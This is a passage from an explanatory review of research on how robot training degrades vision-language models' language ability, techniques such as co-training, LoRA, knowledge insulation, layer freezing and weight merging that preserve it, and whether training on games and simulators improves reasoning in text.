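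OpenVLA is the most revealing case. A probe found the right answer 68.7 percent of the time from its backbone and 64.6 percent from its action layers, but on emotion, attribute, state and counting, the robot chose correctly only 48 to 51 percent of the time. Information about the answer reached the layers that control the arm but didn't affect where the robot put the cube. This fits the idea of spurious forgetting, although the broken link here is between knowledge and movement rather than between knowledge and text, which Zhou and colleagues studied.

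But probes can overstate a model's knowledge. Each probe is trained on correct answers, so it may learn to detect a raised corner of the mouth even if the model has no link between that feature and the word "smiling". Reporting only the best of many layers also biases the scores upward. Running the same probes on Prismatic would show how much information OpenVLA had before robot training, and running them on a network with random weights would show how much the probes can learn without a trained model.

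A relearning test like the one for robot skills could help show whether robot training erases knowledge or only leaves it unused. Researchers could take OpenVLA, which scores zero on written benchmarks, and train it briefly on ordinary image-text data that contains no celebrities. If it could then name celebrities, the knowledge must have survived robot training. If it could describe a face but not say whose it was, the knowledge was probably gone. Developers would have to teach lost knowledge again or restore it from the original weights, whereas the model might need only a little practice to use knowledge it still had.

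## Methods for keeping language ability during robot training

Developers try to prevent the loss of language ability by changing the training data, the format of the actions, or which weights the robot data can alter. A newer method instead repairs the model after robot training, using weights from the original model. Several of these methods preserve most of a model's ability to answer questions about images, but the resources they require vary widely.

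### Mixing in images and text

Co-training, which mixes text or image-text data with the robot data, is the most common method. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the Toyota Research Institute, compared robot policies trained with and without it. They trained 89 policies, using about 4,000 hours of robot and human recordings and 50 million image-text examples.

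Each policy combined PaliGemma 2, a small VLM from Google, with a network that learned movements by flow matching. The researchers tried adding five kinds of data to their own robot recordings: questions and answers about images, written descriptions of the robot's movements, recordings from other robots, videos of people, and movements converted into tokens. They then ran standard tests on the backbones of some of the trained policies on their own. The table shows the scores as percentages.

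| Benchmark | PaliGemma 2 before robot training | Robot data only | Image questions added | All useful data added | PaliGemma 2 tuned to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 31.7 | 0.1 | 57.7 | 58.0 | 59.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 24 | 2 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| SEED | 24 | 3 | 49 | 63 | 70 |
| MMBench | 1 | 0 | 26 | 56 | 68 |
| SpatialEval | 26 | 2 | 28 | 33 | 34 |

The backbone trained on robot data alone lost all ability to produce language. The co-trained backbone scored far above the original PaliGemma 2, but the original is a poor baseline because it had not been trained to follow instructions. Its 1 percent on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, suggests that it rarely answered in the expected form. The instruction-tuned version in the last column is a fairer comparison. The policy trained on all the useful data scored below it on seven of the study's eight measures and tied on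 the other.

When Lin and colleagues tested each kind of data separately, only the image questions restored these scores. A backbone trained with written descriptions of human videos got 0.02 percent on GQA, so not just any text is enough. Image questions also failed on the perception part of the MME benchmark, where the backbone trained with them scored 88, compared with 702 for the original and 194 after robot training alone. Adding descriptions of the robot's movements raised its score to 978.

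Co-training with image questions also made the robots better at unfamiliar tasks, at working in scenes with changed lighting or textures, and at following instructions, with no significant change on familiar tasks. The policy trained on all the useful data succeeded on 72.6 percent of unfamiliar simulated tasks, which the researchers report as a 36.4 percent improvement over robot data alone. But that policy had also trained for longer and on recordings from other robots. Adding only those recordings still improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, although the backbone then scored 0.01 percent on GQA, so a robot can evidently get better at new tasks without recovering its ability to answer questions.

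The main drawback is computing time. Each phase of training took about 64 hours on 16 H100 chips, or roughly 1,000 chip-hours, and the policy trained on all the useful data went through three phases, some with larger batches. Developers also have to find a good mixture of robot and image-text data. Lin and colleagues settled on nine robot examples for every image-text example, with a weight of only 0.02 on the text loss. Raising either the share of image-text data or its weight hurt performance on familiar tasks, while lowering them too far removed the benefit on unfamiliar ones.

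Co-training does not always work either, given π0.5's low scores. *Actions as Language* reports that MolmoAct, another co-trained robot model, scored 55.9 on questions about charts but 2.0 on questions about diagrams. A gap that large probably reflects the form of the answers more than knowledge of diagrams.

### Writing movements as words

*Actions as Language* presents VLM2VLA, a method from Princeton University that does not use co-training. Its developers argue that models forget because robot data look too different from anything in pretraining. So they rewrite the data as text, and then train only a small number of added weights.

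Google's Gemini models produced the training text by dividing robot recordings into steps. Each step has a subtask such as "move to lid handle", a rough plan such as "mostly down and slightly right", and the movement itself, written in ordinary digits. Labelling the whole dataset cost about $900. Even before robot training, the vision-language model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, gave these written movements a much higher probability than the same movements written in rarely used tokens, a common format in other robot models.

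The added weights come from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. Ordinary training changes every number in W. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. If B has 4,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,000 columns, together they contain 128,000 weights, or 0.8 percent as many. The rank, which is 16 here, limits the change to 16 independent patterns, so training has less freedom to rewrite what the layer does. Training can still change the model's behaviour a great deal, because developers usually add such matrices to many layers.

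The VLM2VLA team tested the trained model on 12 visual question-answering benchmarks. They also trained a control version on the same data in the same way, but replaced the digits in the movements with Gemma's ten least likely tokens.

| Benchmark | Gemma 3 before robot training | VLM2VLA, ordinary digits | Control, rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 55.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 |
| MMStar (varied visual reasoning) | 46.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
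| DocVQA (documents) | 80.6 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 46.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 75.0 | 63.9 | 65.5 |

VLM2VLA kept at least 85 percent of Gemma's score on every benchmark. But the control version scored higher than VLM2VLA on five of the 12, so LoRA probably accounts for most of the preserved ability, as the developers suggest. Training all the weights on the movements written in words would have shown how much ability the wording preserves without LoRA.

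LoRA does not always prevent forgetting either. Azevedo and colleagues used it to train a driving model that also wrote its routes as text, yet the model's accuracy on questions about driving scenes fell by three-quarters. The model had 2 billion parameters, compared with Gemma's 12 billion, and it learned to write coordinates without any subtasks or plans in words. Either difference might explain why it forgot more.

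The wording had a clearer effect on the robot's performance. In one test, the robot had to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a *Pokémon* character. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60 percent of 30 attempts and the control version in 30 percent. The control version had kept its knowledge about as well, but it seems to have had more trouble using it to control the robot, much like OpenVLA in the cube test. VLM2VLA could also follow instructions in Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi, none of which appeared in its robot data. OpenVLA did best on the simplest tasks, probably because it had trained on many more robot recordings.

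VLM2VLA is too slow for most practical work because it needed a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each set of movements. LAP avoids this delay by using words only during training. VLM2VLA also can shift the gripper but not rotate it, and it relies on a separate Gemini model to check whether each step has succeeded.

### Blocking the action expert's errors

Knowledge insulation, which LAP also uses, stops the action expert's errors from changing the backbone. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence developed the technique in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

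A model with two weights shows how it works. Suppose the backbone has a weight w of 2 and passes that number to the expert, which multiplies it by its own weight, u, of 0.5. The output is 1. If the correct action is 3, the loss is

(uw − 3)² = (1 − 3)² = 4.

The gradient is 2(uw − 3)w = −8 for the expert's weight u and 2(uw − 3)u = −2 for the backbone's weight w, so ordinary training would increase both. Knowledge insulation treats the backbone's output as a constant when calculating gradients. The backbone's gradient from this loss becomes 0, so only u changes, but the expert still receives the backbone's full output. In a full-sized model, knowledge insulation blocks the gradient in the attention layers, where the expert reads the backbone's internal representations.

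Freezing the backbone would also keep the expert's errors out, but the backbone would then never learn to represent what a robot needs. In tests by Driess and colleagues, robots with frozen backbones scored as low as 0 percent. The researchers therefore train the backbone on image-text data and on movements written as FAST tokens, while the expert learns the same movements by flow matching. After training, only the expert generates the robot's movements.

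Insulated models followed instructions better. When told to put a spoon in a bin, the older π0 picked up a piece of trash instead, while the insulated model picked up the spoon. The insulated model also clearly outperformed all the alternatives on a task that involved opening a kitchen drawer and putting a named object inside. Its advantage was less certain on tabletop tasks, where it scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of error of 0.09. Training on both forms of movement takes about 20 percent more computation, but π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table.

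These results concern which object the robot reaches for, not whether the model can still answer a question. Driess and colleagues' main results include no language benchmarks. Insulation by itself may also do little for language, because it blocks only the expert's errors. The loss on movement tokens still changes the whole backbone, and OpenVLA, which learned movements as tokens and had no expert, scored zero on most written tests. Most of the protection would have to come from the image-text data. When Driess and colleagues included those data, even a version of their model without insulation followed instructions well.

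In contrast, Lin and colleagues found that training the backbone on FAST tokens brought no overall benefit and made policies worse at unfamiliar tasks. However, their backbones could learn directly from the flow-matching loss, whereas an insulated backbone has to learn about movement from the tokens. They suggest that the tokens might help with much larger robot datasets.

### Freezing the lower layers

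VLAct, described in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), freezes only part of the backbone. Its developers trained Qwen3-VL-4B on recordings from several types of robot. They froze the vision encoder and the lower half of the language layers, which they expected to hold the most general visual features and the early links between images and words. The upper layers could still learn about actions.

| Layers frozen during robot training | Success on LIBERO-Plus | Success on RoboTwin 2.0 |
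|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 77.1% |
| Vision encoder | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Vision encoder and lower half of language layers | 82.6% | 80.5% |

Freezing layers requires no extra data or computation. In this experiment it also improved robot performance on both simulated benchmarks, even though fewer weights could adapt. Most of the gain came from protecting the vision encoder, which fits earlier evidence that robot training damages visual ability as well as language.

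The developers also mixed in image captions, which raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 75.0 to 82.6 percent, a larger gain than freezing gave. Questions about object positions and text-only instructions also helped, but less. The gain from text-only instructions suggests that the benefit doesn't come entirely from better vision. The Qwen-VLA experiment had left that question open.

*Beyond Data Scaling* reports robot success rates but no language scores. The protection also ends when VLAct's developers adapt the model to a particular robot, because they unfreeze every layer, drop the captions and train on action data alone. Other models forgot the most under these conditions, so the finished policy may have lost language ability that the backbone had before this stage.

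### Merging the weights after training

Parameter merging needs no access to the original training run. Aissi and colleagues start with two finished models, a VLM and the robot model that someone else built from it, and combine their weights. For each matrix of weights that the two have in common, they first subtract:

Δ = W(VLA) − W(VLM).

Δ contains everything that robot training changed in that matrix. Adding all of it back to the VLM gives the robot model, and adding none of it gives the VLM. Adding half would be a simple compromise, but it would weaken useful and harmful changes alike. Aissi and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard technique that splits any matrix into a sum of simple components:

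Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one pattern in the layer's input, v, and adds one pattern, u, to its output. The singular value σ gives the component's size, and the largest comes first. The merged matrix scales each component by its own coefficient, α, between 0 and 1:

W(merged) = W(VLM) + α₁σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + α₂σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here is an invented example with a matrix of four weights, whose difference has two components with singular values of 3 and 1.

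| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Robot model | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First component | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second component | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Merged, with α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

Suppose the first component ruins the model's sentences and contributes nothing to movement, while the robot needs the second to grasp a cup. Setting the first component's coefficient to 0 and the second's to 1 removes the damage and keeps the skill. A single coefficient for the whole matrix would scale both components equally, so it couldn't remove the damage without also removing the skill.

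In a real model nobody knows in advance which components matter, so Aissi and colleagues learn the coefficients by gradient descent. They collected 5,000 images from simulated robot tasks, with captions from the VLM and movements from the robot model, and set some aside for testing. The loss penalises the merged model for bad captions, wrong movements, and departures from the VLM's text predictions or the robot model's movement predictions. The weights of both source models stay fixed, and only about 380,000 coefficients change. Learning them takes about three hours on one H100 chip, compared with roughly 1,000 chip-hours for a single phase of the Toyota training.

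The table shows the results for π0.5 and PaliGemma, the VLM it is built on. VQAv2 tests how well a model answers questions about images, and the last three rows give success rates on simulated robot tasks.

| Test | PaliGemma | π0.5 | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 accuracy | 53.8 | 8.2 | 48.7 |
| Captioning (overlap with human captions) | 33.6 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| Questions about the state of objects in robot scenes | 44.4 | 8.8 | 32.3 |
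| Robot tasks: finding the right location | 0 | 88.0 | 89.3 |
| Robot tasks: varied goals | 0 | 90.0 | 88.1 |
| Robot tasks: varied objects | 0 | 96.0 | 93.3 |

Merging recovered 40.5 of the 45.6 points that π0.5 had lost relative to PaliGemma on VQAv2, and average robot success fell only from 91.3 to 90.2 percent. Coarser methods failed. Learning one coefficient per layer raised VQAv2 accuracy to 38.2, but the robot succeeded in at most about 6 percent of its attempts.

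The trade-off was worse on harder tasks and with another model. On three harder kitchen tasks, π0.5's average success fell from 51 to 45 percent after merging. For π0-FAST, which produces words and movements through the same output layer, VQAv2 accuracy rose only from 9.9 to 28.9 percent, while success on the simpler robot tasks fell from 80 to 71 percent. Aissi and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The method also requires the original VLM, which must have the same architecture as the robot model.

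The learned coefficients suggest that the damage to language lies in the largest changes robot training made to the weights. For π0.5, the coefficients averaged 0 for the 200 largest components and rose to about 0.8 for much smaller ones. So the largest changes were largely unnecessary for moving the robot, and the model's language recovered once they were removed. The robot skill was spread over many small changes. When the researchers allowed only the 16 largest components, the merged model wrote good captions but never completed a task. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with so few components is almost the original VLM.

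Merging π0.5 with the original weights doesn't show whether π0.5 still had its knowledge, since the original weights could have supplied whatever was missing. But 5,000 captions of simulated scenes could hardly have taught the model to answer general questions about photographs, so the ability it recovered must have come from what PaliGemma had already learned.

### Whether any method beats the original model

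Merging raised the language score from 8.2 to 48.7, which restored most of the ability lost in robot training but was still below the 53.8 that PaliGemma scored before that training. One experimental version, whose coefficients Aissi and colleagues learned without the action loss, wrote slightly better captions than PaliGemma (34.6 against 33.6) but failed at every robot task.

The co-trained Toyota backbones beat the original PaliGemma 2 by wide margins, but mostly because they had been trained to answer questions. One of them also beat the instruction-tuned version on SpatialEval, 39 percent to 34. Its training data included millions of questions about spatial relations, which are a more obvious cause than the robot recordings. Training PaliGemma 2 on the same questions without any robot data would show which was responsible, but Lin and colleagues do not report such a model.

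VLM2VLA is the most interesting case, because it started from a model that could already follow instructions and trained on no general image questions. It scored higher than Gemma on three of the 12 benchmarks: ChartQA, MMStar and MME, where the score rose from 1,182 to 1,392. It scored lower on the other nine. The control version learned from the same robot recordings, subtasks and plans but beat Gemma on none of the 12, so robot experience alone can't explain the three gains. The two versions differed only in how they wrote numbers. Practice with ordinary decimals may well help a model read charts, and training on tables of prices might produce gains just as large, though it is harder to see why decimals would help with MMStar.

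All the language benchmarks in these studies involve images, and none of the developers checked whether robot training made the backbone worse at skills such as algebra. It may have done so even where the backbone still describes images as well as before, just as SIMA 2 became worse at competition mathematics.

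## Whether playing games and acting in simulators improves reasoning in text

Most robot developers only try to limit the damage that robot training does to a model's language ability. Other researchers train models in simulators and games because they expect this to improve reasoning, and several report gains on tests unrelated to games. The gains look real, but models also improve after training on written logic puzzles, which involve no images or simulated environment.

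### Household chores turned into exercises

Xiang and colleagues trained language models on written accounts of a simulated household, using a simulator called VirtualHome. A search program planned the chores. It earned 2 points for each part of a goal it achieved, such as getting a fork onto the table, and lost 0.1 points at every step, which discouraged pointless actions. The simulator also recorded the movements of every object while other agents wandered at random.

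The researchers turned these records into four kinds of written exercise. The language model had to plan a chore, identify a chore from its plan, count the objects in a place, or list the rooms an object had passed through. In a typical counting exercise, Tom puts an apple on the bookshelf, scrubs a plate in the kitchen and puts it on the bookshelf too. The model has to count the items on the bookshelf.

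The average gain of 64.28 percent covers 18 tasks according to the paper's abstract, though the paper's tables list 19. None differs much from the training exercises. Seven are versions of the exercises, and four ask new questions about the same kind of household. The other eight come from bAbI, a collection of short reasoning tests, and were chosen because they match the skills in the exercises. The table shows some results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

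| Task | Relation to the training exercises | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the rooms an object passed through | Same exercise | 33.9 | 98.7 |
| Counting objects in a place | Nearly the same | 30.4 | 67.0 |
| Choosing the object a chore needs | New question about a household | 77.8 | 85.4 |
| Choosing the object a chore doesn't need | New question about a household | 35.2 | 39.5 |
| bAbI: listing what a person is holding | Similar skill | 34.7 | 85.0 |
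| bAbI: combining two facts to locate an object | Similar skill | 40.5 | 26.1 |

Gains were largest on tasks that closely resemble the exercises and much smaller on the new household questions. A larger model, LLaMA-13B, improved on two of those four questions and got worse on the other two.

Xiang and colleagues also trained their smallest model, GPT-Neo, with one exercise left out at a time. For three of the four exercises, leaving the exercise out eliminated the gain on the matching test. For example, the model scored 85.9 at tracking objects after the full training, 29.9 when the training left out object tracking, and 30.8 before any training. It had apparently learned the particular exercises and gained little general understanding of households that carried over between them. The exception was counting, where the model scored slightly higher without the counting exercise.

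It is also unclear how much the simulator contributed. A short program could write any number of stories about Tom and the bookshelf by shuffling names, objects and rooms, without simulating a house. A model trained on such stories would have been a useful control.

### Protecting the weights that matter for language

To preserve the models' general ability, Xiang and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. The method first estimates the importance of each weight i from a sample of the original training text:

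Fᵢ = average of gᵢ²,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the text loss with respect to that weight. A weight is important if a small change to it would change the text loss a lot. Training on the new exercises then minimises

total loss = loss on the exercises + λ × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the current value of the weight, vᵢ is its value before the new training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

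Suppose λ is 1, one weight has an importance of 4, and another has an importance of 0.01. Moving the important weight by 0.5 adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the loss. Moving the unimportant one just as far adds only 0.0025, so training will mostly change the unimportant one.

This method needs the old text only once, to calculate the importances, while co-training needs it throughout. But it uses more memory, because the program has to hold the original weights and the importances as well as the model in training. Xiang and colleagues reduced the memory use by combining the penalty with LoRA. LoRA stores the change to each weight separately, so the penalty can apply directly to that change.

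LoRA protected GPT-Neo's general language ability better than the penalty did, and combining them worked best. The model's perplexity on general text rose from 4.120 to 4.995 with the penalty alone, to 4.360 with LoRA alone, and to 4.193 with both. Fine-tuning GPT-J without either protection even made it worse at some household questions, such as counting, where its score fell from 30.4 to 16.5.

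They also tested GPT-J on six tasks from SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests, and report that the trained model matched or beat the original. But the original scored only 41 to 59 percent, and most of these tests have two possible answers, so it had little ability to lose. The perplexity results are better evidence that the models kept their language ability, although they don't show whether the models could still reason about anything outside a household.

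### Snake, rotated objects and mathematics

More recent studies use RL and test models on subjects further from the training data. Xie and colleagues trained the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two games, Snake and Rotation. In Rotation, the model sees two pictures of an object and must say whether the object was turned by 90 or 180 degrees. In both games, the model writes out its reasoning and earns a reward if its answer is right.

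The table compares the result with MM-Eureka, which another team made from the same VLM by RL on mathematics problems.

| Tests, all with images | Before training | Trained on both games | MM-Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.1 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 | 28.4 |
| CLEVR+ (arithmetic about pictured blocks) | 54.9 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| University subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 | 46.4 |
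| General vision | 72.4 | 72.2 | 71.8 |

The game-trained model improved on all four kinds of reasoning test and kept its general visual ability. However, its 28.7-point lead over MM-Eureka in geometry is misleading. The lead comes from one of the two geometry tests, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8 percent and the original VLM scored 45.6 percent. A drop that large probably means MM-Eureka gave its answers in the wrong format. MM-Eureka was slightly ahead on the other geometry test.

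CLEVR+ accounts for much of the overall improvement. MM-Eureka, which was trained on mathematics problems, gained almost as much on CLEVR+, so that gain doesn't depend on games. Training on games added 2.9 points on the mathematics tests. The game-trained model also learned from more data, with 72,000 examples compared with about 12,000 for MM-Eureka.

The training prompts in *Play to Generalize* contain some mathematics, although the abstract says that the model improved without seeing any equations or worked solutions. The Snake prompt tells the model to find the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances (the number of squares across plus the number up or down). The Rotation prompts explain how to use rotation matrices and polar coordinates, with worked examples.

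Training on Snake alone raised the mathematics average from 47.7 to 49.4 with these hints, but only to 48.0 without them. Playing Snake may therefore teach less mathematics than following mathematical advice about how to play it. The hints made less difference for Rotation, where the average reached 49.3 with them and 48.9 without.

Xie and colleagues also trained their game-trained model on the same mathematics problems as MM-Eureka, with the same settings. It scored 51.8, compared with 50.1 for MM-Eureka. A model may learn partly different things from games and mathematics, but the model trained on both also had more training in total. A first stage of ordinary visual puzzles might have helped as much as the games did.

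Another test suggests that RL did not widen the range of problems the model could solve. The researchers gave each model many attempts at each mathematics problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. With enough attempts, the VLM without RL solved more problems than either trained model. Training on games or mathematics seems to have made the model more likely to answer correctly on the first try when it could already solve the problem occasionally.

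### One hundred games drawn in text

Every test in the Snake study includes images, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning in text. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested text reasoning directly. Its games are grids of characters, with an arrow for the player, an S for stone and a legend to explain the symbols. The model chooses a named action, such as moving right, and then receives the new grid. Like *Zork*, these games are embodied training without a camera or fine movement.

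They trained Qwen3.5-4B by RL on 100 of these games, including mazes, dungeons, arcade games and survival games in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. They trained a second copy with the same RL method on 100 mathematics problems, and a third on 100 programming problems. All three copies then made three attempts at each of the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises.

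| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

This is the best evidence that acting in a simulated world can improve reasoning in text. The gain of 7.44 points over the untrained model is much larger than chance in the test would produce. With a lower limit on the length of answers, accuracy also rose on the 23 kinds of problem that are not games, from 48.5 to 58.1 percent.

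The lead over mathematics training is much less certain. It is 1.19 points (95 percent interval 0.38 to 2.02) and appears only when the models can write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer. The mathematics-trained model was ahead at limits of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and there was no clear difference at about 16,000. The interval also excludes variation between training runs, because Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each model only once.

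The comparison may also favour games. The model faced new situations every time it played, whereas the 100 mathematics problems stayed the same, and its progress on them soon levelled off. A single game can involve hundreds of moves, each with its own reasoning, while an attempt at a mathematics problem produces one answer. Training on a larger and more varied set of mathematics problems might have worked as well as training on games.

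Part of the improvement probably comes from shorter answers. The untrained model hit the length limit in 22.55 percent of its attempts, and the game-trained model in 6.54 percent. The average answer shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. During the games the model could write at most 4,096 tokens per move, which may have taught it to reach a decision sooner. But training on mathematics and programming also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so brevity doesn't explain why some kinds of training worked better than others.

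The gains varied by type of problem. With the limit of about 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose by 14.7 points on puzzles that require the model to work out a rule from example grids and by 12.2 points on games, both of which closely resemble the training. Accuracy also rose by more than 8 points each on algebra and problems about networks, but by only 2.7 points on a group of tasks labelled "cognition".

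The researchers found no such benefit in competition mathematics or software engineering. On seven sets of problems from MathArena, which collects recent mathematics competitions, accuracy went from 78.55 to 78.42 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, it fell from 9.6 to 7.2 percent, and on a harder version it rose from 8.0 to 8.9 percent. None of these changes can be distinguished from chance. The model avoided a drop in mathematics like SIMA 2's, but its training on games seems to help mainly with puzzles.

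### Logic puzzles as a control

These gains may come from embodiment, but they could also come from RL on any task that requires several steps of reasoning and has an answer a program can check. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide a useful comparison in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, though they did not design it to test embodiment. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B by RL on mathematics, programming or logic puzzles, then tested each version on all three.

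In one set of puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model reads what the characters say about one another and must work out who is a knight. It sees no images, takes no actions in a world and gives only one answer per puzzle.

After training on 5,400 of these puzzles, the base model (not yet trained to follow instructions) rose from an average of 22.48 to 35.92 percent on three mathematics tests. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, it rose from 56.4 to 68.4 percent. The instruction-tuned version improved less on MATH500, from 69.0 to 73.2 percent, but still gained more points than Snake and Rotation produced on mathematics with images. The tests and models differ, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

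A model can therefore get better at mathematics by training on puzzles, without sensing or interacting with anything. Training on mathematics also raised the base model's average puzzle score from 9.07 to 24.08 percent. Both kinds of task presumably draw on the same habits, such as checking cases one by one and rejecting contradictions.

Some of the gain from puzzles may have little to do with reasoning. The base model scored 1 percent on Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, mainly because it failed to use every number exactly once. Puzzle training raised the score to 19 percent, perhaps by teaching the model to follow the rules of a question. Its score on AIME 2024 also rose, from 10 to 20 percent, but this gain is uncertain because the test has only 30 questions and another table in the paper gives 10 percent for what appears to be the same trained model.

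Small changes in the wording around a question can matter even more. After puzzle training, the instruction-tuned model scored 73.2 percent on MATH500 when the prompt used the same layout as in training, but 1.8 percent when the layout was different. Researchers comparing a model before and after game training could easily mistake such an effect for a change in reasoning.

Training on puzzles can also worsen performance on other tasks. Training on knights and knaves lowered the base model's programming average from 67.46 to 56.09 percent. Training on a different set of logic puzzles lowered the instruction-tuned model's score on Countdown from 24.35 to 2.47 percent, a drop that Li and colleagues attribute to the puzzles' fixed format. Mixing several kinds of task reduced some of these losses, and the model trained on mathematics, programming and puzzles together had the best overall average.

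An exact control for the text games would train Qwen3.5-4B on 100 kinds of generated logic puzzle, with new puzzles each time and the same amount of writing. If that model also scored about 63 percent on Reasoning Gym, the gain could be explained without the games' worlds or the model's control over them.

### Images compared with text

In the Snake study, training with only a written description of the board produced about four-fifths of the total gain. For mathematics alone, text raised the average score from 47.7 to 48.5 and text with images raised it to 49.4, so images accounted for about half of a small gain. The tests contained images, so practice at reading pictures could have raised scores even if the model's reasoning did not improve.

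In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to play *Super Mario Land* from images of the screen, often for more than 100 turns. On each turn, the model described the screen, explained its plan and named the buttons to press. It learned first from about 5,000 game images with explanations written by a stronger model, then from tens of millions of samples of its own play. Its average progress through the five training levels rose from 270 to 1,512, compared with 310 for GPT-5.4.

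| Test | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU (questions from many academic subjects) | 69.00 | 70.77 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 54.64 | 53.52 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 71.11 | 71.11 |

The model became far better at the game but not clearly better or worse at anything else. It answered about 16 more of the 900 MMMU questions correctly, and most of that gain had already appeared after it studied the written explanations. This is good evidence that the model kept its ability to answer questions about images. Writing out its reasoning before every move may have helped, though Shi and colleagues did not test a version that only pressed buttons.

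Between them, four of the studies cover every combination of images and interaction:

| Study | Images in training | Model's actions change what it sees next | Improvement outside the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Mathematics |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes | No | Mathematics and geometry with images |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | No | Yes | Generated reasoning problems |
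| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None that is clear |

The model that both saw and acted gained the least, which suggests that seeing and acting were not what improved reasoning. However, the studies used different models and tests, and *Super Mario Land* rewards timing more than deduction. A game that required long plans might have produced a different result.

Images can even hinder learning. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built 179 visual tasks and games for training VLMs, and could change what information the model received without changing the game. Adding a written caption to the image improved learning in every environment where they tried it, and leaving out the rules sometimes prevented learning altogether. These choices mattered more than the choice of RL algorithm. They also found that training on a narrow range of visual tasks could make a model worse at others,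 while varied training transferred more widely.

The format of the text also matters. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had versions of GPT-5.6 play Craftax, a survival game, from three kinds of input, without any further training. One version, Sol, earned 11.4 percent of the maximum reward from character grids, 3.7 percent from images and 0.3 percent from a list of objects with their coordinates. Each figure is an average of only five games, and the three formats did not contain exactly the same information. But the result suggests that models can do better or worse with text than with images, depending on whether the text preserves the layout of the scene.

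### Acting compared with watching

The training method makes a large difference to whether games improve reasoning. When Xie and colleagues used the Snake data for supervised training, in which the model copies correct answers, its mathematics average fell from 47.7 to 38.0 and its geometry average from 44.8 to 32.1. RL on the same data raised both. Similarly, *Game-RL* (2025), which trains VLMs on questions about some of its 30 games and tests them on the others, reports that copying written reasoning did not transfer well beyond the training games. SIMA 2 lost a quarter of its mathematics score while copying human players, then recovered some of it during RL.

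This is a difference between training a model to copy answers and rewarding it for its own. Reinforcement learning lets a model keep its own way of reasoning and strengthens whatever leads to correct answers, while copying pushes it towards somebody else's answers, which may be short or in an unfamiliar style. The difference isn't evidence that acting in a world improves reasoning, because the model in the Snake study never controlled which position came next.

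Interaction might still help by supplying problems of the right difficulty. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models on two-player text games and found that they got better at mathematics. Models that played against copies of themselves kept improving, while training against fixed opponents failed. An opponent that improves along with the model keeps the game challenging. The paper also found that the models used some of the same methods in the games and in mathematics, such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

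However, developers can adjust difficulty without interaction. Xie and colleagues got better results from Snake when they excluded positions with long snakes, which were too hard for the model. Li and colleagues raised accuracy on knights and knaves puzzles from 94.29 to 97.29 percent by ordering them from easy to hard, and to 99.71 percent by also updating the reference model and resetting the optimiser after each stage. An improving opponent may therefore be a convenient source of suitably difficult problems rather than of a special kind of understanding.

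Models can also learn more from watching when the recordings include mistakes. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) trained language models on artificial records of agents interacting in a spatial planning task. The models only read the records. They coped better with situations an expert working alone would rarely get into, presumably because the records showed how to recover from errors.

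The equivalent of Held and Hein's kitten experiment for the text games would be to train a second copy of Qwen3.5-4B on the complete record of the first copy's play. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not do this. Their result shows that a model can improve at written reasoning by playing, but not whether the model had to make the moves itself.

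## Whether sight and action change what a model knows about words

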